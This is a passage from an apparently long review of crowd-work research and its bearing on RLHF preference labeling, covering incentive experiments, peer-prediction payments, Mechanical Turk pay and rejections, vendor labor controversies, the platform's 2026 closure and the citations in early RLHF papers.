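*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives on a single Mechanical Turk task. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they anticipated other workers' answers. Most of the other schemes made little difference. Ho, Suri and colleagues note in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that Shaw and colleagues tested 14 schemes, four of which tied pay to performance, and that the bonus was only 3 cents on top of 30 cents base pay. With so many comparisons, one or two could look significant by chance.

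Ho and colleagues ran larger experiments on Mechanical Turk. In one, 1,000 workers looked for 20 typos that the researchers had inserted into an article of 500 to 700 words. All received a base payment of 50 cents. Some received no bonus, some received an unconditional $1 bonus, and some could earn a $1 bonus by finding 75 percent of the typos that other workers found. About half of the workers in each group also read that they would receive the base payment if they found at least one typo.

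Among workers without this guarantee, both kinds of bonus increased the number of typos found by about 1.3. The conditional bonus was cheaper because only about half of the workers earned it. Workers offered the conditional bonus were paid 97 cents on average, compared with $1.50 for those who received the unconditional bonus.

The guarantee made workers less careful. Among those with no bonus, it reduced the number of typos found by 1.5. Ho and colleagues concluded that workers normally fear rejection, so even a fixed payment on Mechanical Turk was partly a payment for performance. They described a worker's choice with this formula:

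U(q) = p × P(base|q) + b × P(bonus|q) − c(q)

Here q is the quality of the work, p is the base payment and b is the bonus. P(base|q) and P(bonus|q) are the worker's own estimates of the chance of getting each payment, and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The worker picks the q that maximizes U(q). A higher base payment can improve work even without a bonus, because the worker loses more if the work is rejected. Guaranteeing the base payment removes most of that reason to be careful.

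Workers' beliefs about the required quality also affected their work. Ho and colleagues offered some workers a bonus for finding 5 typos and others a bonus for finding 25 percent of the typos found by other workers. The article had 20 typos, so the two targets were nearly the same, but workers given the percentage target found 1.9 more typos on average. They didn't know how many typos there were, so they may have aimed higher to be safe.

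### When a bonus can change the answer

A bonus can improve the work only if trying harder produces better answers. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing the results of four tasks with how long workers had spent on them. They offered a $1 bonus on top of a base payment of 50 cents in each task:

| Task | Workers who took longer | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | Found 0.42 more typos per extra minute | About 1.3 more typos |
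| Deciding whether two images were identical | Got 0.17 more answers right per extra minute | More correct answers than under any other payment tested |
| Transcribing handwriting | Were not significantly more accurate | No significant difference |
| Transcribing accented speech | Were not significantly more accurate | No significant difference |

Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2 percent of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. In the speech task, those workers were only 75.4 percent accurate, but the bonus didn't help there either, since money doesn't make words in a strong accent easier to understand.

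The link between time and quality is only a correlation, and it may arise because conscientious people both work slowly and do well. With just four tasks, the pattern could also have another cause. But it agrees with Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 laboratory studies, which found that performance pay helped on tasks where extra effort improved the result.

The size of the bonus helps explain the conflicting results. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading task, a bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, and across the amounts they tested, each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found. Shaw and colleagues' 3-cent bonus may have been too small to have an effect. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin and colleagues (2013) tested bonuses of 4 to 32 cents and found that the amount alone made no difference. But the experiment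 had no group without a bonus, and because the base payment was only 1 cent, even 4 cents may have been enough to get workers' full effort. The amount did matter when it changed between two similar tasks, which suggests that workers judge a bonus partly by what they received before.

Mason and Watts's result is harder to explain, because careful sorting should improve the order of the images. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have shown workers the standard they had to meet, so higher pay did not make them try to exceed it to avoid rejection. This is plausible, but a direct test would have to vary both the pay and the instructions.

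Some preference judgments resemble proofreading, because a labeler who takes longer can check a quotation or open a link. Others resemble the speech task, because an extra dollar is unlikely to improve the judgment of a labeler who finds two poems equally good.

### Why paying for agreement can backfire

Paying for quality is difficult when there is no answer key, but a developer could pay labelers for matching another labeler's answer. Ho and colleagues based a proofreading bonus on other workers' answers, which worked because two people are unlikely to report the same typo unless it is there. Agreement is weaker evidence of careful work when workers can easily guess the usual answer.

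Suppose Dana and Eli check the same AI answers for factual errors. A careful reader notices an error 40 percent of the time and never reports one that isn't there. When Dana finds an error, she knows that Eli will probably miss it. If she earns $1 when her report matches his, she will make 40 cents on average by saying "error" and 60 cents by saying "fine". She therefore earns more by hiding what she found.

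Peer prediction changes the payment so that Dana does better by telling the truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes it among the older methods that could help developers collect honest feedback. In a simple version, the requester:

1. estimates how likely Eli is to report an error after each possible report from Dana, which is 40 percent if she says "error" and 5 percent if she says "fine"
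2. treats the matching percentage as Dana's forecast, f, of Eli's report
3. pays her 1 − (f − e)² dollars, where e is 1 if Eli reports an error and 0 if he doesn't

The 5 percent figure comes from the chance that an answer contains an error that Dana missed and Eli noticed. The formula in step 3 pays most on average when the forecast matches what Dana really believes. The table shows her average payment in dollars if Eli reads carefully and reports honestly, except in the last row:

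| What Dana sees and says | Payment for matching | Peer prediction | Matching, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees an error, says "error" | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Sees an error, says "fine" | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sees no error, says "fine" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Sees no error, says "error" | 0.05 | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| Average over all answers if both are honest | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
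| Neither reads and both always say "fine" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under peer prediction, honesty is Dana's best choice as long as Eli is honest too. But the last row shows that they could both earn slightly more by not reading and always saying "fine." The last column shows a way to prevent this, based on an idea that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013. The requester pays Dana $1 when her report matches Eli's on the same answer and deducts $1 when her report on one answer matches his report on a different, randomly chosen one, so always saying "fine" earns nothing. The requester can add these amounts to a base payment so that nobody ends up owing money.

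In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each worker gives an answer and predicts how other workers will answer. The requester doesn't need to know the probabilities. Suppose Dana and Eli are in a large group judging an answer that contains an error. Dana notices it and predicts that 40 percent of the group will report an error, while Eli misses it and predicts 5 percent. If everyone else reasons as Dana or Eli does and 40 percent report an error, the average prediction is only about 12 percent, using the geometric mean that the method requires.

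The method gives points for answers that are more common than people predicted. A worker who answers "Error" earns log(0.40/0.12), or about 1.2 points, although it is the minority answer. A worker who answers "Fine" loses about 0.3 points because that answer was less common than people predicted. Workers also earn points for accurate predictions. Shaw and colleagues' most successful workers also had to think about what others would say, although this may have helped simply by making them think harder.

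### Limits of peer payments for preference data

These methods reward labelers for information that helps predict other labelers' answers, and a shared shortcut can be more predictable than careful judgment. If two labelers read carefully and agree on 73 percent of comparisons, the payment corrected for chance averages 23 cents per comparison. If both always choose the longer output, they agree every time on the same comparison and half the time on different ones, so the payment averages 50 cents. They don't need to talk to each other to do this, since length is an obvious thing to look at.

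Labelers with minority preferences will often disagree with a randomly chosen peer, even when they answer honestly. Peer prediction can avoid paying them less for this only if the requester correctly estimates what each answer implies about other people's answers.

Even a well-designed score may stop rewarding honesty if the developer turns it into a bonus with a cutoff. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that the usual guarantees assume a worker's satisfaction rises in proportion to the score. Suppose honest work reliably earns 7 points, while random guessing earns 5 on average but sometimes more than 8. If the bonus requires 8 points, the worker has a better chance of getting it by guessing. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that avoids this problem for questions with two possible answers.

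*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar payment for rankings. It pays each person according to how closely their ranking matches a random peer's, measured by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two labelers rank four outputs and agree on five of the six pairs, the score is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. The researchers tested the method on simulated data and an existing dataset of people's sushi preferences. These tests can show how the payments respond to honest rankings, but not whether the payments make anyone read more carefully.

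### Hourly pay in RLHF projects

Early RLHF projects used simpler incentives. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic paid workers by the hour instead of by the task, and found that this made it easier to encourage careful conversations. The WebGPT researchers and Stiennon and colleagues also paid by the hour.

A labeler who earns 50 cents per comparison makes $15 an hour by spending two minutes on each one and $60 by spending 30 seconds. WebGPT's comparisons took about 10 minutes each on average, so a labeler paid a fixed fee per comparison could have doubled their hourly earnings by skipping half of the checks. Hourly pay removes this reason to rush, but it can encourage slow work and doesn't directly reward good choices.

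The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom argued in 1991 that if an employer rewards only the part of the work that is easy to measure, workers may neglect the rest, so a flat wage can be better than payment for output. This doesn't always happen. Ho and colleagues cite Edward Lazear's study of a windshield replacement company, where workers became more productive after the company switched from hourly pay to payment per windshield. Other research reports that quality did not suffer. But a customer will probably notice a leaking windshield, while a badly judged comparison in a dataset usually goes unnoticed.

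*Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared volunteers with workers paid under several schemes on a difficult crowd work task, and found that requesters could use pay to trade quality for speed. This gives some support to Anthropic's experience. However, Bai and colleagues did not randomly assign workers to hourly or per-task pay, so the hourly workers may have differed in other ways. They also described the quality of the conversations, not of the workers' choices.

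### The 2025 models of labeler incentives

In 2025, researchers began to model how developers should pay preference labelers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a labeler is careful on some comparisons and answers the rest at random. The labeler decides how often to be careful by weighing the pay against the effort. Because comparisons have no answer key, the developer checks whether labelers are consistent with themselves instead of relying only on experts. This avoids penalizing people for unusual tastes, but a labeler who always chooses the longer output would look perfectly consistent.

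They compare two ways to pay labelers based on such checks. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to labelers who pass, while a linear contract pays in proportion to their average score. Under either contract, the developer does worse than if it could observe effort directly. With a binary contract, this shortfall shrinks as slowly as the variance of a gold question test, because labelers can aim to just pass. With a linear contract, every improvement raises a labeler's pay, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks.

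These rates describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, not its size, so they don't establish that a linear contract is better with only a few dozen checks. The model also assumes that labelers understand the contract and respond rationally. A developer should be cautious about that assumption, because Ho and colleagues' proofreaders gave very different results for nearly identical targets.

In their gold question study, Liu, Cai and colleagues also assume that labelers dislike risk. If labelers didn't mind risk, they would care only about their average pay, and one test question would be enough. But real labelers would reasonably object to losing a large bonus over one accidental click.

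Besides the coin flipper, the same study describes a careless labeler who is less sensitive to differences in quality, and who chooses A over B with probability σ(θ(r_A − r_B)), where θ is the amount of effort from 0 to 1. The two descriptions have different consequences for a bonus based on easy gold questions:

| Labeler at half effort | Correct when the score gap is 1 | Correct when the score gap is 4 | Passes 8 of 10 questions with a gap of 4 |
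|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin half the time | 62% | 74% | about 50% |
| Is half as sensitive to quality | 62% | 88% | about 89% |

A labeler who skims is probably closer to the second description, since even a quick look is enough to spot a terrible answer. Such a labeler would usually earn the bonus while doing no better than chance on close comparisons. Liu, Cai and colleagues' experiment with 90 people compared different types of gold question, so it doesn't show whether a bonus would have changed how carefully people worked.

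In other models, labelers want to influence the policy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the effect of exaggeration by using a median. Suppose three labelers' choices imply that a policy should give brevity weights of 1, 2 and 6 respectively. The average is 3, and the third labeler could raise it to 6 by pretending to want 15, but the median would stay at 2. This protection can make the final policy worse, and it addresses manipulation rather than carelessness. A paid labeler who never uses the model has little reason to manipulate it, but a volunteer with strong political views might have more.

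### Evidence from preference labeling

There is little direct evidence on how pay affects the quality of preference data. A good test would randomly assign similar labelers to different payment schemes, then compare their choices and the reward models trained on those choices. None of the experiments described here did this.

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) found that clear rules and higher pay improved image labeling. Workers in the incentive groups earned £4.50 an hour, plus a £3 bonus if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct. In a pilot without the bonus, workers were right 77.2 percent of the time, which would give them about a 59 percent chance of earning it. Increasing their accuracy by 10 percentage points would raise that chance to 87 percent and earn them an average of 84 pence more. That is a substantial reward for extra care, but it depended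 on the images having correct answers to check against.

*Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* raises the same difficulty about earlier research, much of which used tasks that researchers could score objectively. Developers could partly address this by planting factual errors in some outputs and measuring how often labelers on each payment scheme notice them. For comparisons that depend on taste, they could check how consistently labelers answer repeated questions and include pairs in which the longer output is clearly worse, which would help catch labelers who choose by length.

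## Working conditions and their effect on the data

Experiments on pay usually change only the pay offered. Outside an experiment, a worker's income also depended on whether requesters accepted the work, how much time went unpaid, and which tasks the worker could see. Platforms and vendors controlled most of these conditions, and their rules may have affected both the workers and their answers.

### Rejections and access to tasks

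A requester on Mechanical Turk could refuse to pay for an answer and still use it. Amazon's terms gave requesters the rights to everything workers submitted, including rejected work (Irani and Silberman, 2013, *Turkopticon*).

Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which requesters used to decide who could take their tasks. In 2014, the default settings admitted workers with an approval rate of at least 95 percent and at least 1,000 approved tasks, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*. Some requesters required a higher rate, such as 98 percent in the *MisinfoEval* study.

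With a cutoff of 95 percent, a worker needs 19 approvals to offset one rejection. With a cutoff of 98 percent, the number is 49. Suppose a requester's answer key is wrong and the requester rejects 50 answers from each of three workers who had no earlier rejections:

| Tasks approved before | Approval rate afterwards | Approvals needed to return to 95% | Approvals needed to return to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
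| 500 | 90.9% | 450 | 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 95.2% | none | 1,450 |
| 5,000 | 99.0% | none | none |

One mistake by a requester could therefore shut a newer worker out of much of the marketplace while barely affecting an experienced one. The newer worker would also find it harder to recover because the system hid tasks with high cutoffs.

Workers could protest a rejection, but one large requester told Irani and Silberman that reading a worker's email cost more than he had paid for the work. The head of a crowdsourcing company said his team used complaints to find faults in its system for checking answers. If many workers objected, the team might change the system, but it rarely reversed past rejections.

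It's hard to say how often requesters rejected good work. When Irani and Silberman asked workers what a workers' bill of rights should contain, 35 of the 67 who answered said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) later found that requesters had rejected only 0.6 percent of about a million tasks with a known outcome.

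The first question invited complaints, and the second figure leaves out the 70 percent of tasks whose outcome the researchers didn't know. Workers could also avoid rejections by "returning" a task, which meant giving it up unfinished and unpaid, so the rejection rate could be low even if workers strongly feared rejection. A worker near the 95 percent cutoff had good reason to return a task whenever the chance of approval seemed lower than 95 percent. Workers in Hara and colleagues' data returned 12.8 percent of tasks, though the records don't give their reasons.

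### What workers earned

*Being A Turker* (Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2014) draws on seven months that one researcher spent reading Turker Nation, a forum for Mechanical Turk workers. The forum's members wrote about the tasks as work and did them mainly for the money, though some enjoyed certain tasks or would accept slightly less for an interesting one. Some requesters and researchers had supposed that people did the tasks mainly for fun, since the pay was so low.

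Members discussing their 2012 earnings reported amounts from about $50 to about $15,000. The highest was close to a year's full-time pay at the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Members didn't say how many hours they had worked, so their hourly pay can't be calculated.

Hara and colleagues measured time directly, using records they collected from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser extension that showed the hourly pay of tasks. The records covered 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The researchers still had to decide what counted as working time, and they compared three methods.

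The first method adds up the time between accepting each task and submitting or returning it. This counts some minutes more than once, because workers often accepted several tasks together to reserve them. The second method counts overlapping time only once. The third also includes gaps of up to a minute between tasks. In the table, total earnings per hour are the workers' combined earnings, about $256,000, divided by the hours under each method.

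| Method | Hours worked | Total earnings per hour | Median worker's hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task timed separately | 143,981 | $1.78 | $1.77 |
| Overlapping time counted once | 98,427 | $2.60 | $2.11 |
| Overlapping time counted once, plus short gaps | 103,030 | $2.48 | $1.99 |

By the first method, only about 4 percent of workers earned more than the federal minimum wage.

Returned tasks were the largest source of unpaid time, at 45,778 hours. Short gaps between tasks added about 4,600 hours, and known rejections only 240. The figure for returned tasks is the least certain. Half of these tasks lasted less than 29 seconds, but the average was over six minutes. If every returned task had lasted 29 seconds, the total would have been about 3,600 hours. Most of the time therefore came from a minority of long tasks, and in some of these the worker may have just left a page open.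 The researchers removed unusually long durations from submitted tasks but apparently not from returned ones.

Other choices made pay look higher than it was. None of the methods counted gaps of more than a minute, even if the worker spent them looking for the next task or reading reviews of a requester. The workers in the sample had all chosen to install a tool for tracking their pay, so they may not have been typical.

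Hara and colleagues also write that median pay would rise from $1.77 to $3.18 an hour if one ignored unpaid work. But the first figure is a median across workers and the second is across stretches of work. Part of the increase comes from this change of unit, so the increase doesn't measure how much unpaid time lowered a typical worker's hourly pay.

Pay varied by requester and by task. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour and the median requester $4.57, but some of the lowest-paying requesters posted a very large number of tasks. Data transcription paid a median of $1.24 an hour, while tasks that involved interpretation, such as rating articles or evaluating videos, paid a median of $8.94. Interpretation tasks are more similar to preference labeling, so the overall median is a poor estimate of what early preference labelers earned.

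Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, reported higher pay. Using 26 million completed assignments from CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run online studies, they estimated that average pay rose from $5.48 an hour in late 2015 to $6.85 by the end of 2019. They disclosed that they all worked for CloudResearch. The company has an interest in researchers continuing to use marketplaces like Mechanical Turk.

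The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. When Hara and colleagues left out tasks that paid nothing and averaged over tasks instead of workers, they got $6.53 an hour. Moss and colleagues also counted only completed assignments, so their estimate is closer to the hourly pay for a paid task while someone was doing it. The $2 estimate is closer to what a typical worker earned per hour when time spent on failed attempts is included.

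Moss and colleagues also surveyed 2,026 American workers, chosen at random from groups with different amounts of experience. About 56 percent described Mechanical Turk as paid leisure, 37 percent as part-time work and 7.5 percent as full-time work. Nearly 20 percent used the money for essential expenses.

These are percentages of workers, not of tasks. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that the most active 20 percent of workers did 80 percent of the tasks. Experienced workers were less likely to call crowd work leisure, although fewer than 20 percent of even the most experienced group called it full-time work. A requester's data therefore came disproportionately from people who treated the tasks as a job.

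### Turkopticon and Dynamo

Requesters could look up a worker's record, but workers had no official way to check a requester's. Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon to fill this gap. It was a browser extension that put a button next to each requester's name in the list of tasks. Pointing at the button brought up other workers' ratings of four things:

- how well the requester responded to messages
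- how well the tasks paid for the time they took
- how fairly the requester approved and rejected work
- how quickly the requester approved work and paid

Reviewers had to add a written comment, which helped readers judge whether to believe the scores. The site partly hid reviewers' email addresses so that requesters couldn't retaliate. Some requesters then tried to review themselves, and the developers recruited experienced workers as moderators. By September 2013, about 21,000 people had registered, according to a document published by IG Metall, a German trade union.

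The developers used separate ratings because workers wanted different things, but the scores could still be ambiguous. Irani and Silberman note that a task paying $2 an hour might seem generous to a worker in India and insulting to one in the United States.

Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, tested whether Turkopticon reviews were useful. In one experiment, they worked for requesters with different ratings and earned about 40 percent more per hour from well-rated ones, who had quicker tasks and rejected less work. In another, they posted tasks from accounts with good and bad reputations. Those with good reputations attracted workers about twice as fast, but the quality of the work was the same.

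Turkopticon helped workers avoid bad requesters but did not change the rules on rejection. Its makers, Irani and Silberman, hoped that Amazon would build its own version, for example by showing how often each requester rejected work. The IG Metall document complains that Amazon executives instead said "the community handles the problems." Irani and Silberman also worried that by helping workers put up with the marketplace, they were making it more acceptable.

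*We Are Dynamo* (Salehi, Irani, Bernstein and colleagues, 2015) describes Dynamo, a site where workers could propose ideas for collective campaigns anonymously, vote on them and organize around the popular ones. Workers wrote guidelines for academic requesters, which covered fair pay and clear communication, and letters to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos. The researchers saw campaigns stall when nobody took the next step, or break down in arguments. Organizers had to work continually to keep campaigns going, and the software could not replace that work.

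Turkopticon later became an organization run by workers. In *Turkopticon: From Software to Worker Organizing*, Irani names Sherry Stanley as the first Mechanical Turk worker to be its lead organizer.

### Clients, vendors and other people's categories

Workers on an open marketplace could at least choose among requesters, while staff at annotation companies have little choice about their tasks and receive the client's instructions through managers. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) used interviews and fieldwork to study two such companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria, whose employees labeled images for computer vision systems.

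Miceli and colleagues argue that labels mainly reflect the assumptions of the people who order them. They saw little room for annotators' personal views, which researchers often blame for bias in labels. Clients decided which categories to use, managers explained how to apply them, and reviewers checked that the annotators had done so. Annotators could ask about a difficult image, but the client's interpretation was final.

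This close study of two companies did not measure how many labels would have changed if annotators had been free to disagree. For preference data, it suggests that a developer who asks why labelers prefer something should first check what they were told to prefer, whether in the instructions or by managers and reviewers. High agreement could come from a shared opinion or from a reviewer who sends back every label that differs.

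AI developers have largely moved from open marketplaces to vendors. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) names Scale AI and Surge AI as examples and says such vendors offer vetted experts for difficult judgments. Vendors can train people and keep teams together, which suits preference labeling. But they stand between the labeler and the developer, so each company can say another is responsible for working conditions.

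### Labelers for language models

TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (Perrigo, 2023) is the best-known account of such work. Workers at the vendor Sama labeled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, including the abuse of children. OpenAI used their labels to train a filter for harmful text. The labels were part of making the same kind of product safe to use, though they were not preference comparisons.

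TIME drew on contracts, pay slips and interviews with four workers, and Sama disputed several points:

| Issue | What TIME reported | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | About $1.32 to $2 an hour | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax |
| Workload in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 passages, according to three workers | 70 passages |
| Psychological support | Sessions were rare and unhelpful, according to all four workers | Individual and group counseling was available at any time |

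OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said this also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors' salaries. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022. Workers no longer had to read the material, but some lost a monthly bonus for explicit content and others lost their jobs.

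For the Washington Post article *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'*, Tan and Cabato (2023) interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI. All but two said Remotasks had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for finished tasks. Scale replied that delays or interruptions were "exceedingly rare." The reporters didn't choose interviewees at random, so the interviews can't show how common the problem was. Scale gave no figures in its reply that would let outsiders check its claim.

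Labelers could also lose all their work at once, as when Remotasks stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024. Rest of World reported that workers had received little explanation. Secrecy makes it harder for labelers to anticipate such decisions. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) describes annotators who signed nondisclosure agreements and worked on code-named projects, often without knowing which company would use their labels.

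Some disputes reached American courts and regulators. In January 2025, contractors sued Scale in California, alleging psychological harm from writing and reviewing disturbing prompts without adequate support. Scale told TechCrunch that workers received advance notice of sensitive content, could opt out at any time and had access to wellness programs. TechCrunch also reported that the US Department of Labor had investigated Scale's compliance with the law on fair pay and working conditions, then dropped the investigation in May 2025. Neither the complaint nor the dropped investigation establishes whether Scale broke the law.

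Pay differs greatly between countries and projects. Bansal (2025) reported in The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* that American raters employed by the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 to $21 an hour. They complained mainly about pace and job security. One rater said her time for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, which made her doubt the quality of her work. Google replied that suppliers employed the raters, and that the ratings were one of many measures of its systems and did not directly affect its models.

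### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon announced in July 2026 that Mechanical Turk would accept no new customers after July 30. On August 25, it announced that the marketplace would close on September 30. Amazon gave no reason in the notice beyond an "assessment" of its services. Krista Pawloski, an organizer with Turkopticon, told reporters that the platform had been in decline for years. According to Mint, she believes Amazon had invested less in it while rivals were attracting its workers.

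Kauffman (2026) reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only some workers saw the closure announcement at the top of their screens, and that most of the workers she encountered heard about it from one another. Amazon emailed workers two days later, about a month before the closure.

Kauffman turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home, and it became her full-time job. She rejects the argument that workers freely chose low pay, because she had no realistic alternative. As a Turkopticon organizer, she dealt with mass rejections and with account suspensions that she attributes to faulty algorithms. Some workers lost access because they shared an internet address with a family member.

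News reports said Mechanical Turk once had more than 500,000 workers, but that figure refers to registrations. Far fewer people were active at any time, and for many of them the closure meant losing some extra money. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* quotes Pawloski as saying some people still did the work nearly full time and were worried. An Amazon spokesperson said the company was focused on "delivering the best possible experience" for its customers.

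Requesters had until October 30 to approve the last submissions and pay bonuses, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026), and transaction records were to remain available until January 28, 2027. Workers' approval rates, which some had protected for years by avoiding risky tasks, no longer gave them access to any work.

### From working conditions to answers

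Workers who fear rejection may give the answer they think a requester expects. Irani and Silberman describe requesters whose software discarded answers that differed from the majority, so an unusual answer put a worker's pay at risk even if it was defensible. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* cites researchers who received emails from workers about feeling pressure to be approved for payment.

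Researchers have found that fear of rejection can increase effort. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders found fewer typos when their base pay was guaranteed. Their task had correct answers, which a preference comparison may not have. It is plausible that fear of rejection makes labelers hide their real preferences, but the support for this is mostly argument rather than measurement. A developer could test it by telling two groups of labelers which style it favors, guaranteeing payment to only one group, and checking whether the other group chose that style more often.

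Fear could also change who does the work. If cautious workers return every confusing task, more of the answers will come from people who don't notice the ambiguity or don't care. The records of returned tasks are consistent with this, but nobody knows how many workers returned tasks out of caution.

Time pressure affects the data more directly, because labelers can't judge text they haven't had time to read. At 250 passages in a nine-hour shift without breaks, Sama's workers would have had about 2.2 minutes for each, compared with 7.7 minutes at Sama's figure of 70 passages. TIME reported that passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary speed, so at the higher workload, workers could have read the longest passages in full only by saving time on shorter ones. The disagreement over workload therefore matters for label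 quality as well as for the workers.

Ho and colleagues' proofreading results support the link between time and quality, but only as a correlation. For preference labels, the evidence is mainly labelers' own accounts, such as the Google rater's. No study discussed here gave similar labelers different time limits and compared the reward models trained on their choices.

When labelers leave, a project can lose what they have learned about the instructions and difficult cases. Hara and colleagues cite earlier research that associates poor working conditions with low quality and high turnover, but an association doesn't show which caused which. In *BeaverTails*, better criteria explain all but about 10 percentage points of the rise in agreement, and practice may account for some of the rest. A vendor that kept replacing its team could lose any gain from practice each time, but the project didn't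 test this.

Secrecy and distance from the developer can leave ambiguities unresolved. According to TIME, a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was unclear, and the documents contained no answer. Labelers who get no answer have to guess, and they may guess differently. One case doesn't show how often this happened, but given the earlier research on unclear tasks, such guesses probably reduce consistency.

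Disturbing material might also affect judgment, if labelers skim passages to protect themselves or become used to violence and rate it as less severe. The workers' accounts are evidence of distress, but they don't show whether the distress changed the labels, or in which direction.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that bad treatment produces bad data. In an experiment by Benson and colleagues, requesters with bad reputations got work of the same quality as other requesters, but more slowly. The experiment used short tasks on an open marketplace, where workers could leave a requester they disliked, so it is weak evidence about labelers who have daily quotas and no other job to go to.

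### Fair treatment as a separate question

Some treatment of workers is wrong regardless of its effect on the data. A requester wrongs workers by taking their finished work and refusing to pay for it without good reason, and a vendor wrongs them by exposing them to accounts of child abuse without adequate support.

*Are all "research fields" equal?* discusses academic studies on crowd work marketplaces, focusing on fair pay and the unequal power of researchers and workers. Research ethics normally requires that participants be able to leave a study without penalty. On Mechanical Turk, a worker who stopped halfway and returned the task lost all pay for it, which was a penalty for leaving.

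Moss and colleagues offer the strongest evidence against treating all crowd work as exploitation. Ninety percent of the workers they surveyed were satisfied with their stress level. Workers valued being able to work from home at hours they chose, and the median worker would have wanted $20 an hour to give up Mechanical Turk for another job. Yet 65 percent said they were underpaid. People can reasonably prefer a job to their alternatives and still object to its terms, and workers who had good work rejected are no better off because most others are satisfied.

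Keeping the two claims apart also matters in practice, because a developer who raises pay only to get better labels has a reason to cut it again if the labels don't improve. Fair treatment and good labels can also conflict. Ho and colleagues' guarantee protected workers from unfair rejection but made them less careful. A requester could keep the guarantee and add a bonus for careful work, although this costs more than threatening not to pay.

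## What preference data collection took from crowd work research

Many methods in the early RLHF projects resemble those of crowd work research, but the resemblance doesn't show where the methods came from. Developers may have read the research, hired people who already used its methods, or worked out the same answers independently. The developers' reference lists, practices and the people they worked with each provide some evidence.

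### What the early papers cited

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach that OpenAI later applied to language models. The researchers trained AI agents to control simulated robots and play video games, using people's choices between short clips of the agents' behavior. The table covers the reference lists of this paper and four later OpenAI papers.

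Each entry in a list counts once. The third column counts works on any subject from the CSCW, CHI and HCOMP conferences. The fourth counts works from any field that mainly concern how to collect or check judgments from paid workers, including borderline cases but not datasets that crowd workers helped to build.

| Paper | References | From CSCW, CHI or HCOMP | On collecting judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
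| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 48 | 0 | 1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 73 | 0 | 2 |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | about 90 | 0 | 0 |

The one conference paper is about Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures together, and has nothing to do with paid work. Of the three works on collecting judgments, only one supported a decision about how to collect them. Stiennon and colleagues cited that study, on the wording of questions for judging chatbots, to support their choice of comparisons over ratings. They cited another, on the cost of human evaluation, as evidence that automatic measures of quality are poor. Ziegler and colleagues cited the third, on how reliably people rate translations, only as an example of reward learning.

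The InstructGPT paper cites several language tests that crowd workers helped write. It also cites a paper with "crowdsourcing" in its title, which used instructions written for crowd workers to train models. It relies on the products of crowd work but cites no research on how to organize that work, although it describes the design of labeling interfaces as an interesting problem in human-computer interaction, the subject of CHI. The WebGPT paper cites a review from political science on how framing affects opinions and one from medicine on people's tendency to trust automated advice too much.

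A missing citation doesn't rule out influence. Someone who has used gold questions for years may not think to cite a paper for them, and machine learning papers tend to put labeling details in an appendix. The five papers also came from overlapping groups of researchers, so they are weak evidence of how other developers cite.

### What the projects did

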